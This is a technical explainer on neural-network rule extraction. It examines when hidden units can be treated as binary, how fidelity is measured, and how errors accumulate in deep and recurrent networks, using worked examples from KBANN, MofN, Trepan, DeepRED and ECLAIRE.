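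Instead of adding a level, we could try to make the on/off reading accurate by moving the activations closer to 0 or 1. If we multiply the net inputs of both hidden units in the four-input network by 5, their possible activations become 0.0006, 0.08 and 0.92. These are all fairly close to 0 or 1, and both units are read as on or off for the same inputs as before.

| True inputs in the two pairs | 4h₁ + 4h₂, original | 4h₁ + 4h₂, steepened | Steepened network |
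|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.46 | 0.004 | off |
| 0 and 1 | 2.24 | 0.31 | off |
| 1 and 1 | 3.02 | 0.61 | off |
| 0 and 2 | 3.22 | 3.70 | **on** |
| 1 and 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | on |
| 2 and 2 | 4.98 | 7.39 | on |

The rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" is unchanged, but its fidelity is now 100% because steepening changed the network to match it. The network's output is now on for 1100 and 0011, where it was originally off. If the task was to detect at least three true inputs, the original network was right on every input and the steepened one is wrong on those two.

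Until the multiplying factor reaches about 3.8, the network still computes "at least 3 of 4", and the extracted rule is wrong.

A fidelity score is therefore informative only if we know which network it refers to. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) acknowledges that treating units as binary can lose precision, and recommends a sigmoid with a steepness constant above 100. The network is trained with this steep sigmoid, so its weights can adapt to it, which they can't do if the sigmoid is made steeper after training.

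### Which graded activations carry information?

A graded activation is harmless if the shift it causes leaves the later unit on the same side of zero. It is also harmless, after a small correction, if the hidden unit only ever has two activations. Suppose these are p when the unit is off and q when it is on. Its contribution to the later unit is then

v × h = v × p + v × (q − p) × b

If a hidden unit has only two activation levels, p and q, and feeds a later unit through a weight v, we can replace it with a Boolean unit exactly by adding v × p to the later unit's bias and changing the weight to v × (q − p). This works however far p and q are from the sigmoid's limits. For example, after Lu and colleagues grouped the activations in their network, the second hidden unit had just two levels, 0 and 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, an activation of 0 is as unsaturated as possible, but one true-or-false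 condition is enough to describe the unit.

When a hidden unit's activation takes only two values, the threshold must lie between them. If those values are 0.6 and 0.9, the usual threshold of 0.5 would treat the unit as always on and lose the distinction between them.

When two inputs produce the same on/off pattern in the hidden units but different answers, the rules must use the graded activations to distinguish them. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag's *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits* shows how much a few graded activations can compute. Its task can be pictured as two committees with n members each, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one committee has at least half its members in favour. The paper proves that a network with four sigmoid hidden units and one output unit can compute this for committees of any size.

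The construction turns each committee's vote into a number, u for the first and v for the second, which is positive if at least half the members are in favour and negative otherwise. The answer is "yes" when u and v have opposite signs, which happens exactly when u − v is further from zero than u + v. A pair of sigmoid units can measure how far a number z is from zero. For example, if the units have net inputs of −1 + z and −1 − z, their activations add up to 0.54 when z is 0, 0.56 when z is ±0.5, and 0.62 when z is ±1. One pair does this for u − v, another does it for u + v, and the output unit compares the totals.

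If we scale the votes so that u − v and u + v always lie between −1 and 1, all four hidden units have negative net inputs on every possible input. The units therefore always count as "off", so the extracted rules cannot distinguish any two votes, although the network gets every vote right.

Choosing better thresholds or weights would not solve this problem. Maass and colleagues prove that no fixed number of threshold units in one hidden layer is enough to compute the function for every committee size, however large the weights are. By contrast, a sigmoid network can imitate a threshold network of the same size, because sufficiently large weights nearly saturate its units.

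Enough threshold units together can make up for the difference between a sigmoid and a single threshold. Maass and colleagues replace each sigmoid hidden unit with a staircase, a group of threshold units that have the same incoming weights but switch on at different points. In the four-input network, a two-step staircase is enough for each hidden unit. Its output starts at 0.18, rises by 0.20 when at least one input in the pair is true, and rises by another 0.24 when both are.

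The number of steps depends on the margin, which is the minimum distance that Maass and colleagues require between the network's output and the value that separates "yes" from "no". Without a margin, a tiny change in any unit could reverse the answer. They make the steps small enough that the errors, after being multiplied by the later weights, total less than the margin. If the margin does not shrink too quickly and the weights do not grow too quickly as inputs are added, the number of threshold units grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. A computer can handle that many units, but each step is another condition that the extracted rules may have to include.

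## In which trained networks did the assumption fail, and how was that measured?

Craven objected in 1996 that hidden units in trained networks often have graded activations, so threshold functions do not approximate them closely. Craven made the same objection for output units, especially in networks that choose the class whose unit is most active, but gave no measurements and cited no study for this. The objection appears in a review of earlier methods that leads up to Craven's own method, Trepan, which ignores the hidden units.

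Craven had some evidence from the 1991 splice-junction paper he co-wrote, in which the hidden units that did not come from experts' rules were less likely to end up near 0 or 1. The soft units of the bridge network and the three-level unit in NeuroRule are also exceptions. But "often" is a claim about trained networks in general, and three examples are not enough to establish how common the exceptions are.

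### Networks that learned intermediate values

Some of the best-documented exceptions are older than rule extraction itself. Rumelhart and colleagues published the hidden activations of several small networks, including an encoder with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Exactly one input is on at a time, and the network has to turn on the matching output. Three on/off units have eight combinations, just enough to give each input its own code, so a solution with only 0s and 1s exists. The network found a different one:

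| Input that is on | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

According to Rumelhart and colleagues, the encoder often finds a solution with only 0s and 1s, but it used intermediate values in this run and many others.

Treating the hidden units as Boolean means counting each activation of 0.5 as either on or off, and every choice gives two inputs the same code. If 0.5 counts as off, inputs 1 and 8 both get 000, and if it counts as on, inputs 6 and 7 both get 101. Using a different cutoff for each unit doesn't help, because then either inputs 1 and 7 or inputs 6 and 8 share a code. Rules that use these codes must therefore get at least one of the eight inputs wrong. This might not hold for the unrounded activations,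 because the published values have only one decimal place and two values printed as 0.5 could lie on different sides of a cutoff.

In 2026 the Sutro Group had an AI coding agent repeat this experiment 30 times from different starting weights. cybertronai's *8-3-8 backprop encoder* reports that all 30 networks reproduced every input, but only 21 still had eight distinct codes after the agent rounded the hidden activations to 0 or 1. In the other nine, typically one pair of inputs shared a code. The networks differed only in their starting weights, so those weights determined whether the hidden units could be treated as on or off. With a wider range of starting weights, only 9 of 30 networks kept eight distinct codes.

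The threshold version can still give wrong answers when the codes are distinct, because the output weights were trained with the unrounded activations. New output weights would be enough to fix this, since the eight codes are the corners of a cube and a single threshold unit can separate any one corner from the rest.

Rumelhart and colleagues also built a network whose task required graded activations. It had two inputs, and each of the four input patterns had to turn on a different output. All the information had to pass through one hidden unit before reaching a second hidden layer and the outputs. The unit's activation was 0 for the pattern 10, 0.2 for 11, 0.6 for 00 and 1 for 01. Treating the unit as on or off merges the patterns into two pairs, so at most two of the four answers can be right. This shows that backpropagation can learn intermediate values when a task requires them, but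 it is little evidence about ordinary networks. The learning rate was also unusually low, which makes intermediate values easier to obtain.

The assumption can also fail at output units, as a simplified rerun shows. cybertronai's *2-bit distributed-to-local with 1-unit bottleneck* removed the second hidden layer, and the remaining hidden unit learned activations of 0.007, 0.167, 0.553 and 0.971. Each output unit has only this one input, so its activation can only rise or only fall as the hidden activation grows. An output that is above 0.5 at 0.167 must therefore also be above 0.5 either at 0.007 or at both of the higher values, so no output can be above 0.5 for the second pattern alone. The network still gets all four patterns right because the correct output is always the most active one. Thresholding the outputs therefore misreads the network even if the hidden activation is left unchanged.

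Thrun gives a more practical case, a network with five hidden units that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. He considered unit-by-unit extraction difficult because the units' activations are real-valued and no single unit stands for a clear concept. He does not list the activations, but five on/off units have only 32 combinations, so the threshold version could predict at most 32 positions for an arm that moves continuously.

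Other networks fit the assumption well. Rumelhart and colleagues published the weights of a network for "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Its hidden unit has a weight of −6.4 from each input and a bias of 2.2. The output unit has a weight of −4.2 from each input, −9.4 from the hidden unit, and a bias of 6.3. This is enough to try the replacement by hand:

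| Inputs | Hidden activation | Output's net input | Output's net input with a threshold hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.90 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 0.00 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

No answer changes, and the rules "h if neither input is on" and "yes if not h and not both inputs are on" describe the network correctly.

### Why ordinary training often stops short of saturation

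A unit saturates only if its net input is large, which usually takes large weights. Towell and Shavlik trained their networks with weight decay, multiplying each weight by 0.99999 after every example, so weights shrank unless training on the examples offset the decay. On their smaller DNA problem, a training set had about 95 examples, each presented up to 500 times, for a maximum of about 47,500 steps. Over that many steps, decay alone would reduce a weight of 4 to about 2.5. If the bias shrank in proportion, a KBANN unit that started with an activation of 0.88 would end at 0.78.

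This is the largest effect decay could have, since the training examples counteract it and training could end much earlier. Towell and Shavlik used decay because Hinton had suggested that it makes networks easier to interpret. It shrinks weights that the task doesn't need towards zero, which leaves fewer conditions in the rules. Decay can therefore shorten the rules but also make it less accurate to treat the units as on or off.

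Later work confirms the link between weights and saturation. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error Neural Network Loss Functions* (2019) notes that hidden units become more saturated as the weights move further from zero. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) measures this in networks that physicists use to describe the inside of the proton. A parameter γ controls the typical size of the starting weights, and a smaller γ gives larger weights. Saturation was significant when γ was below about 2 and negligible when it was above about 3. The networks had not yet been trained, so the measurement isolates the effect of weight size.

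When training stops also matters. Towell and Shavlik stopped training once the outputs were within 0.20 of their targets, the network had seen each example 500 times, or classification had not improved over five passes through the examples. None of these conditions measured the hidden units. In the encoder rerun, cybertronai found that the network reached 100% accuracy well before its hidden units finished saturating. The number of distinct rounded codes often stayed at seven for thousands of passes before the last pair separated, so the on/off reading could not have described a network stopped as soon as its answers were right.

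A logistic unit's activation, a, moves slowly as it nears 0 or 1 because backpropagation changes the unit's incoming weights in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Ordinary training also does not directly reward extreme hidden activations, unlike the training in the 2017 polarization experiments.

### What the fidelity figures can tell us

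If graded activations often caused trouble, the extracted rules should disagree with their networks. Towell and Shavlik measured agreement on the training examples for splice junctions and for promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene:

| Method and problem | All examples | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET, splice junctions | 86% | 87% | 38% |
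| SUBSET, promoters | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| MofN, splice junctions | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| MofN, promoters | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row is inconsistent, since 98% and 10% cannot average to 99%. Perhaps the figures come from averaging over runs in different ways. In any case, SUBSET's rules disagreed with the network on about one example in seven or eight, and MofN's on far fewer.

Both methods assume saturation, so graded activations alone cannot explain why one does better. SUBSET's limit on the number of rules may also have lowered its agreement, since Towell and Shavlik say a closer match would generally need many more rules. When they tightened the limit to get a list short enough to print, the rules misclassified about 25% of the training examples.

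Graded activations may still have hurt SUBSET more than MofN, because MofN retrains the biases with a steeper sigmoid, which can repair some of the damage. The published figures do not separate this effect from the others.

A test on the artificial MONKS problems has the same ambiguity. In these problems, a learner classifies 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour, and the correct rules are known. Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN slightly wrong rules and counted how many examples it took to classify all 432 figures correctly. In one case the network reliably learned the first problem from half of the figures, but SUBSET never extracted rules that classified them all correctly. MofN makes the same assumption about activations, yet it needed fewer examples than the network in all but one case. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to MofN eliminating weak links that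 had picked up accidental patterns in the examples. So treating units as on or off was good enough on these problems after MofN had adjusted the network, but the test doesn't show how accurately this described the network before those adjustments.

Craven provides a better comparison, because Trepan does not need the assumption. It learns a decision tree from the network's answers. Craven applied it to the same networks as MofN-sws, a version of MofN that encourages similar weights to cluster during training, so that it can handle networks that do not start from experts' rules. On test examples the results were:

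| Problem | MofN-sws fidelity | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (pronouncing English words) | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Promoters | 89.3% | 91.7% |

Trepan, which doesn't treat hidden units as on or off, disagreed with the networks on about 8% of examples, so disagreement of that size can arise without the assumption. MofN-sws did worse than Trepan by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, and only the difference on promoters was statistically significant. The two methods differ in other ways, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the assumption. But they give no sign that it did much harm in these networks, which is some evidence against the view that graded activations were a frequent and serious problem.

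Another reason for caution is that Craven chose the number of hidden units by cross-validation from 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so some of the networks may have had no hidden units to which the assumption could apply.

The NETtalk problem has five classes, and treating each output unit as a threshold can make several classes true at once, or none. To choose one class, MofN-sws put the classes in a fixed order that minimised false positives on the training examples, then used the first class whose rule applied, or a default class if none did. This always produces an answer, but it replaces the network's comparison of activations with a ranking that is the same for every input.

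### Measuring saturation from the activations

The simplest check is a histogram of each hidden unit's activations. We run the examples through the network and count how many activations fall into each interval between 0 and 1. A saturated unit has a tall bar at each end, or at only one end if it is always on or always off. A unit with three activation levels has a third bar in the middle.

A histogram that combines many units can hide the ones that aren't binary. In the encoder, 20 of the 24 activations are 0 or 1, so a combined histogram looks nearly binary, even though two of the three hidden units also take a middle value. A separate histogram for each unit would show this. According to *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), engineers usually watch a histogram for each layer and hope to see a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 1. Rule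 extraction needs saturated units, but engineers try to avoid them because they barely respond to changes in their weights and so learn slowly.

To reduce the histogram to one number, we can count the activations within some distance d of a limit:

saturation fraction = (activations below d or above 1 − d) / (all activations)

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a measure of this kind to find units that have stopped responding as a network learns one task after another. For the hyperbolic tangent, it counts activations close to −1 or 1. It uses a separate criterion for each family of transfer functions because their ranges differ.

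The saturation fraction can depend heavily on d. In the earlier network with ten hidden units, every activation is just within 0.05 of a limit, so the fraction is 100% for d = 0.05 and 0% for d = 0.04.

Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht (2015), in *Measuring saturation in neural networks*, proposed a measure without such a cutoff. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *TFCheck*, explain how to calculate it. We rescale the activations to run from −1 to 1, so that the middle of the range becomes 0, and sort them into B equal bins. Then

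ρ = (|g₁|N₁ + |g₂|N₂ + … + |g_B|N_B) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_B)

where g₁ is the average activation in the first bin, N₁ is the number of activations in it, and so on. The result hardly changes once there are ten bins or more. It is close to 1 for saturated units, about 0.5 if the activations are spread evenly over the range, and lower if they follow a bell curve around the middle.

Ben Braiek and Khomh built ρ into a tool that warns programmers when training goes wrong. The tool stores each unit's recent outputs, calculates ρ, and reports any layer with too many saturated units. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* uses ρ for the same purpose.

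Because ρ is an average, two units with the same ρ may not be equally safe to treat as Boolean when extracting rules. A unit whose activation is always 0.05 or 0.95 has a ρ of 0.9. So does a unit whose activation is exactly 0 or 1 for 90% of the examples and 0.5 for the rest. The first unit has only two levels, so a corrected on/off reading is exact, but the second has a middle level that the network may use to distinguish examples.

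### Judging a unit by its weights

Alexander and Mozer looked for graded activations without running any examples. For each template, they calculate p*, the value of p that brings it closest to the unit's actual weights. For an m-of-n rule with inputs of −1 and 1,

p* = (sum of the sizes of the n listed weights + q × b) / (n + q²), where q = 1 + n − 2m

and b is the unit's bias. The paper itself swaps the letters and writes "n-of-m".

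For a unit with weights 3.2, 2.8 and 0.3 and a bias of −2.7, the best template for the rule "x₁ and x₂" has weights 2.9, 2.9 and 0 and a bias of −2.9. Both m and n are 2, so q is −1 and p* is (3.2 + 2.8 + 2.7) / 3 = 2.9.

We calculate the extraction error by dividing the sum of the squared differences from this template by the sum of the squared weights, including the bias. This gives 0.23 / 25.46, or 0.9%. Dividing all the unit's weights and its bias by 10 leaves the extraction error at 0.9% but lowers p* to 0.29.

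If a unit matches its template exactly and its inputs are −1 or 1, its net input is never closer to zero than p*. With the hyperbolic tangent, a net input of 2.9 gives an activation of 0.99, and one of 0.29 gives 0.28. If the inputs are 0 or 1 instead, the net input can be as close to zero as half of p*, so even a p* of 5 guarantees only that a positive net input gives a logistic activation of at least 0.92.

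On four small logic problems, average p* ranged from 2.72 to 6.15, and the extracted rules were correct for every pattern. But Alexander and Mozer trained one of the networks with a penalty for hidden activations that were not close to Boolean, so its hidden units' average p* of 5.40 is weak evidence of what ordinary training would have produced.

A high p* can be misleading because the calculation uses only a unit's incoming weights and assumes that its inputs are fully on or off. Suppose the unit that matches "x₁ and x₂" with p* = 2.9 gets its inputs from two hidden units whose activations are 0.5 instead of 1. Its net input is then 1.45 + 1.45 − 2.9 = 0, so its output is 0.5, halfway between on and off.

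Outgoing weights can also lead to a wrong rule. Each hidden unit in the ten-unit network matches the template for "x" perfectly, with p* = 5.9 and an extraction error of zero, but the resulting rule is incorrect. The network with one hidden unit has p* = 1, and its rule is correct.

### Replacing the units and comparing answers

The direct test compares the network's answers with those of its threshold version on the same inputs:

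share of changed answers = (inputs with different answers) / (inputs tested)

It makes sense to replace only the hidden units with threshold units at first, and keep the network's way of choosing an answer. Replacing the output units next shows how many further changes come from ignoring which output is most active. The rules should be simplified last, so that errors from simplifying them are not confused with errors from treating units as on or off.

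The table compares this test with ρ for five small networks. We can calculate everything from their weights or published activations.

| Network | ρ of the hidden units | Answers changed by thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit, "if x, then yes" | 0.24 | 0 of 2 |
| Two hidden units, "at least 3 of 4" | 0.34 | 2 of 16 |
| Encoder of Rumelhart and colleagues | 0.83 | at least 1 of 8 |
| Ten hidden units, always "no" | 0.90 | 1 of 2 |
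| "Exclusive or" of Rumelhart and colleagues | 0.94 | 0 of 4 |

Treating the hidden units as Boolean introduces no errors in the least saturated network, while one of the most saturated gets half its answers wrong. Five tiny networks, three of them built as demonstrations, cannot show how ρ relates to changed answers in practice, but they do show that a high ρ does not guarantee that the answers stay the same.

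The test has to replace all the hidden units with threshold units together. In the ten-unit network, replacing a single unit changes the output's net input by about 0.6, which is too little to cross a margin of about 3, so testing the units one at a time would not reveal the error.

Whether the network is retrained after the replacement also matters. Alexander and Mozer extracted rules from a network with three hidden units that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. They extracted the hidden units' rules first, then briefly retrained the output unit before extracting its rule. The final rules classified 95.2% of test cases correctly, compared with 95.8% for the original network. The on/off hidden units evidently kept most of the information the task needed. But this accuracy was measured after retraining, so it indicates less directly how many answers the on/off reading changed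 at first.

Like fidelity, the test covers only the inputs we try. It shows whether each answer changes, but not how close the unchanged answers came to changing. We can estimate that cautiously with the margin condition, or we can replace the sigmoids with steps gradually. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes a "saturated network" as the limit that a network approaches as all its weights grow without bound and its sigmoids turn into steps. We can therefore multiply all the weights and biases by a slowly increasing factor and record when each answer changes. The ten-unit network changes its answer at a factor of only about 1.24, compared with 3.8 for the "at least 3 of 4" network. The "exclusive or" network's answers never change.

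## How do small errors in single units become large errors in the whole rule set?

An error in a hidden unit's rule can affect only the output unit if the network has one hidden layer, but in a deeper network it can spread to every layer above. Decompositional methods combine the rules by substitution in both cases. In a deep network, they repeat the substitution layer by layer from the output down to the inputs. The final rules don't mention the hidden units, so a reader who finds a wrong rule can't tell which layer the error came from.

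### What rounding does to a small error

Suppose each unit in a deep network receives three links of weight w from the layer below and has a bias of −2.5w. KBANN encodes the rule "on if all three are on" this way, with w = 4. If the three units below all have activation a, the unit's net input is w × (3a − 2.5).

Let the units in the first layer have an activation of 0.95. They count as on, so the joined rules imply that every later layer is on too. Whether this is true depends on w:

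| Layer | Joined rules | Activation if w = 4 | Activation if w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | on | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | on | **0.41** | 1.00 |
| 4 | on | **0.01** | 1.00 |

With w = 12, a second-layer unit would have a net input of 6 if its inputs were exactly 1. The shortfall of 0.05 on each of the three links lowers this to 4.2, which still gives an activation of 0.99. Activations in the second layer are therefore closer to 1 than those in the first, and those in the third are closer still, because the margins are wide enough for each layer to shrink the error it receives.

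With w = 4, the same shortfall lowers the net input from 2 to 1.4, which gives an activation of 0.80. The unit is still on, so the rule for the second layer is correct, but the shortfall has grown from 0.05 to 0.20. In the third layer, this larger shortfall lowers the net input by 2.4, which is more than the margin of 2, so the unit turns off. In the fourth layer, the rules assume an activation of 1, but the network's actual activation is 0.01.

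Only the third layer's rule is wrong about its own unit. The fourth layer's rule correctly implies that its unit is off when the units below are off, but substitution gives it the wrong states for those units. Someone who checked each rule separately, using the true states of the units below, would find one faulty layer and could easily miss that everything above it is wrong too.

### From single units to the whole network

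A rule matches its unit on a given input if it gives the unit's correct on/off state whenever the states of the units below are correct. If every rule matches on that input, the joined rules give the right answer, because the first hidden layer's states are correct, so the second layer's are too, and so on up to the output.

Suppose a network has ten hidden and output units, and each rule matches its unit on 98% of inputs. If the mismatches are independent, all ten rules match on 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of inputs. If they are not independent, all ten still match on at least 80%, because ten rules that each fail on 2% of inputs can together fail on at most 20%. The best case is 98%, when all the rules fail on the same inputs.

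These figures fall quickly as networks grow. If mismatches are independent, every rule matches on only 36% of inputs with 50 units and 13% with 100. The lower limit reaches zero at 50 units. To guarantee that all the rules in a ten-unit network match on 98% of inputs, each rule would have to match on 99.8%.

Fidelity can be higher than the share of inputs on which every rule matches, because a mismatch does not always change the output. If the output is on whenever h₁, h₂ or h₃ is on, and h₃ is on, an error in the rule for h₁ has no effect. Two errors can also cancel. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an odd number of ten intermediate results are true, and each result is independently wrong 2% of the time. Each error reverses the answer, so the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. This happens on about 83% of inputs, compared with the 82% that have no errors, so cancellation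 helps little. With 100 intermediate results, the answer is right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

Even a fidelity of 82% may be less useful than it sounds. If the network outputs "no" for 85% of inputs, the single rule "always no" agrees with it more often. The extracted rules disagree with the network on 18% of inputs, which could include every input for which it outputs "yes".

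### Joining rules with decision trees

The same arithmetic applies to any method that describes each unit approximately and then joins the descriptions, even if it does not put every threshold at 0.5. CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, chooses its thresholds to suit the network. It uses C4.5, a program that learns a decision tree by repeatedly splitting examples on the condition that best separates their classes. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, works through an example with hidden units h₁ and h₂ and inputs i₀ and i₁:

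1. CRED runs the training examples through the network and learns a tree that predicts the answer from the hidden activations. The tree gives the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
2. For each condition in this rule, CRED learns another tree from the inputs. It finds that h₂ > 0.5 if i₀ > 0.5, and also if i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ is either a or b. It finds that h₁ ≤ 0.6 if i₀ ≤ 0.4.
3. CRED substitutes these rules into the first one. The combination of i₀ > 0.5 and i₀ ≤ 0.4 is impossible, so CRED deletes it. What remains is "if i₀ ≤ 0.4 and i₁ is a or b, then class 1".

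CRED doesn't assume that hidden units saturate, but it still rounds their activations. Activations of 0.51 and 0.99 both satisfy "h₂ > 0.5", so the rules treat them alike after the substitution.

CRED handles only one hidden layer. Zilke's DeepRED extends it to any number of layers. DeepRED first learns trees that describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer. For every condition in those trees, it learns a tree in terms of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. It then merges the layers by substitution, starting from the output, and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions as it goes.

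Substitution can multiply the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and there are four ways to satisfy each, it turns into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and each further layer can multiply the number again. Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, and 65 of the runs failed. In 54 of these, the program ran out of memory while merging layers. One run produced a complete set of 275,104 rules, but measuring their fidelity took longer than the 24-hour limit.

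Each tree is also only an approximation. In Zilke's experiments, C4.5 stopped splitting a group of examples once 92%, 95% or 99% of them belonged to the same class, depending on the setting, so a tree could be wrong about the rest of the group. Zilke repeats Thrun's warning that approximate methods can suffer from "cumulative errors" in networks with several layers.

One of the five networks largely avoided this problem. Zilke built it by hand to compute parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. The network consists of seven small "exclusive or" circuits with weights of 7 and −7. Assuming its units are logistic, we calculate that every net input is at least about 2.5 away from zero and every activation is within 0.08 of 0 or 1, in the last layers as well as the first. These margins are wide enough to stop small errors from building up.

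DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that agreed with this network on the other 106. C4.5 did no better than guessing when it learned directly from the inputs and the network's outputs. DeepRED's task was easier because each circuit has only two inputs, so the examples need to cover only four combinations per circuit.

DeepRED did less well on the networks that Zilke trained. On one that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits, DeepRED needed 120,426 conditions to reach 94% fidelity, while C4.5 alone reached about the same fidelity with eight. DeepRED did better on an artificial problem that was hard for decision trees, where its four rules had a fidelity of about 93%. A comparable set from C4.5 had 35 rules and a fidelity of about 92%.

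### Errors that have nothing to do with rounding

Poor fidelity in a deep network may come from rules that fit the examples used to extract them too closely, rather than from rounding. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) tried to repeat Zilke's parity result on fully connected networks with the same number of units in each layer, trained by backpropagation. When DeepRED extracted rules from only some of the possible inputs, the rules were right on at most half of the rest, and more examples made them worse.

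González and colleagues found the cause in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer, which overfitted the examples, with each set of rules depending on most of the inputs. A rule that tests all eight of a network's true-or-false inputs covers only one of the 256 possible combinations, so it doesn't help with a combination that was not among the examples. This would be true even if every hidden unit's output were exactly 0 or 1. Comparing fidelity on the examples used for extraction with fidelity on new ones can reveal overfitting, because overfitted rules do much better on the examples used for extraction, whereas rounding can cause errors on both.

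Weak links that the rules leave out are another source of error, and Towell and Shavlik considered their combined effect the usual reason why rules and network disagree. Suppose that a KBANN unit has a net input of 2 according to its rule, but the rule omits 50 active inputs whose links each have a weight of −0.05. Together these links contribute −2.5, which turns the unit off. The inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so this error doesn't come from rounding, but substitution passes it upwards just as it would a rounding error.

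Simplifying the rules between layers can also introduce errors. CRED merges similar rules by keeping only the conditions on features they share, and of those the more general version. For example, it would merge these two rules:

- if a ≤ 0.3 and b > 4 and c > 2, then class 1
- if a ≤ 0.2 and b > 3 and d > 2, then class 1

The resulting rule is "if a ≤ 0.3 and b > 3, then class 1", which also covers cases where neither c nor d exceeds 2. In a deep network, a rule like this may describe a hidden unit that many other rules depend on, and you can see the rule's effect on the final answer only after the last substitution.

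González and colleagues found that CRED merged rules too aggressively for deep networks. To limit the spread of errors, they added a step to DeepRED that deletes or merges rules only if the result describes its condition more accurately. Even so, the rules for "h > 0.5" and "h ≤ 0.5" may stop being exact opposites, so that both apply to an example or neither does. They avoided contradictory answers by keeping rules for only one class and assigning every other example to the other class. They also retrained some networks before extraction to push the activations towards the ends of their range.

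### Replacing whole rules instead of single conditions

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced an algorithm called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer directly from that layer's activations, instead of passing rules from layer to layer. For each of these rules, it marks the training examples that meet all the conditions at once and learns new rules that pick out those examples from the inputs. It then pools the new rules from all the hidden layers. When several of them apply to a case, a vote among them decides the answer.

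This design changes both the errors and the number of rules. In a network with three hidden layers, DeepRED chains four approximations, one for each step from the output back through the layers to the inputs. ECLAIRE chains at most two, however deep the network is. If a rule has three conditions and four input rules can satisfy each one, DeepRED may produce 64 combinations. ECLAIRE instead learns one set of rules for all three conditions at once, and its total number of rules is the sum of the sizes of the sets it learns for different rules.

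Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, and with DeepRED itself, using a newer tree-learning program, C5.0, in all three. They also tested a pedagogical method in which C5.0 learns from the inputs and the network's answers alone. The table gives the average fidelity on test examples and, for the decompositional methods, the average number of rules:

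| Problem | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | Pedagogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exclusive or" with eight irrelevant inputs | 91.4%, 87 rules | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 53% |
| Breast cancer subtype | 94.7%, 48 rules | 92.3%, 1,573 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 93% |
| Particle physics, smaller data set | 87.4%, 396 rules | 81.1%, 3,617 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 85.4% |
| Particle physics, larger data set | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.1% |
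| Letters of the alphabet | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 4.0%, 13,144 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 60.3% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected ECLAIRE to do better on "exclusive or" because it does not nest several approximations, and its fidelity, which reflects error in the extracted rules, was about three percentage points higher. The difference in rule counts, which reflects how rules multiply, was far larger. On the same problem, REM-D produced 38 times as many rules as ECLAIRE, and DeepRED 105 times as many. The size of REM-D's rule sets also varied widely between training sets, with an average of 3,337 rules and a standard deviation of 6,281. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that small changes in the training examples can produce quite different trees, and that the multiplication of rules then magnifies the differences.

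The two effects are hard to separate because the growth in rules can reduce fidelity. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues often had to stop the trees in REM-D and DeepRED from splitting small groups of examples so that the methods would finish in time. On the larger particle physics problem, the minimum group size was about 30 times as large for REM-D as for ECLAIRE. The rule sets became short enough to use but too coarse to describe the network well. On the letters problem, which has 26 classes, REM-D and DeepRED both did about as well as guessing.

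The breast cancer comparison is fairer because all three methods used the same minimum group size, and ECLAIRE led by 2.4 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from the vote, which lets rules from one layer offset errors in rules from another, so the figure does not measure accumulated error alone.

The last column is another reason not to assume that looking inside a network helps. The pedagogical method had higher fidelity than REM-D and DeepRED on every problem in the table except "exclusive or", and it also beat ECLAIRE on letters. It failed completely on "exclusive or" because neither relevant input helps a decision tree until the tree has split on the other. The decompositional methods could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two inputs.

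### Recurrent networks: one layer, many times

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to calculate new hidden activations from the next symbol and the previous activations, so reading a string of 1,000 symbols is like passing through 1,000 identical layers. If the rules for one step matched the network 99.9% of the time, and mismatches were independent, the rules would match at every step for only about 37% of such strings.

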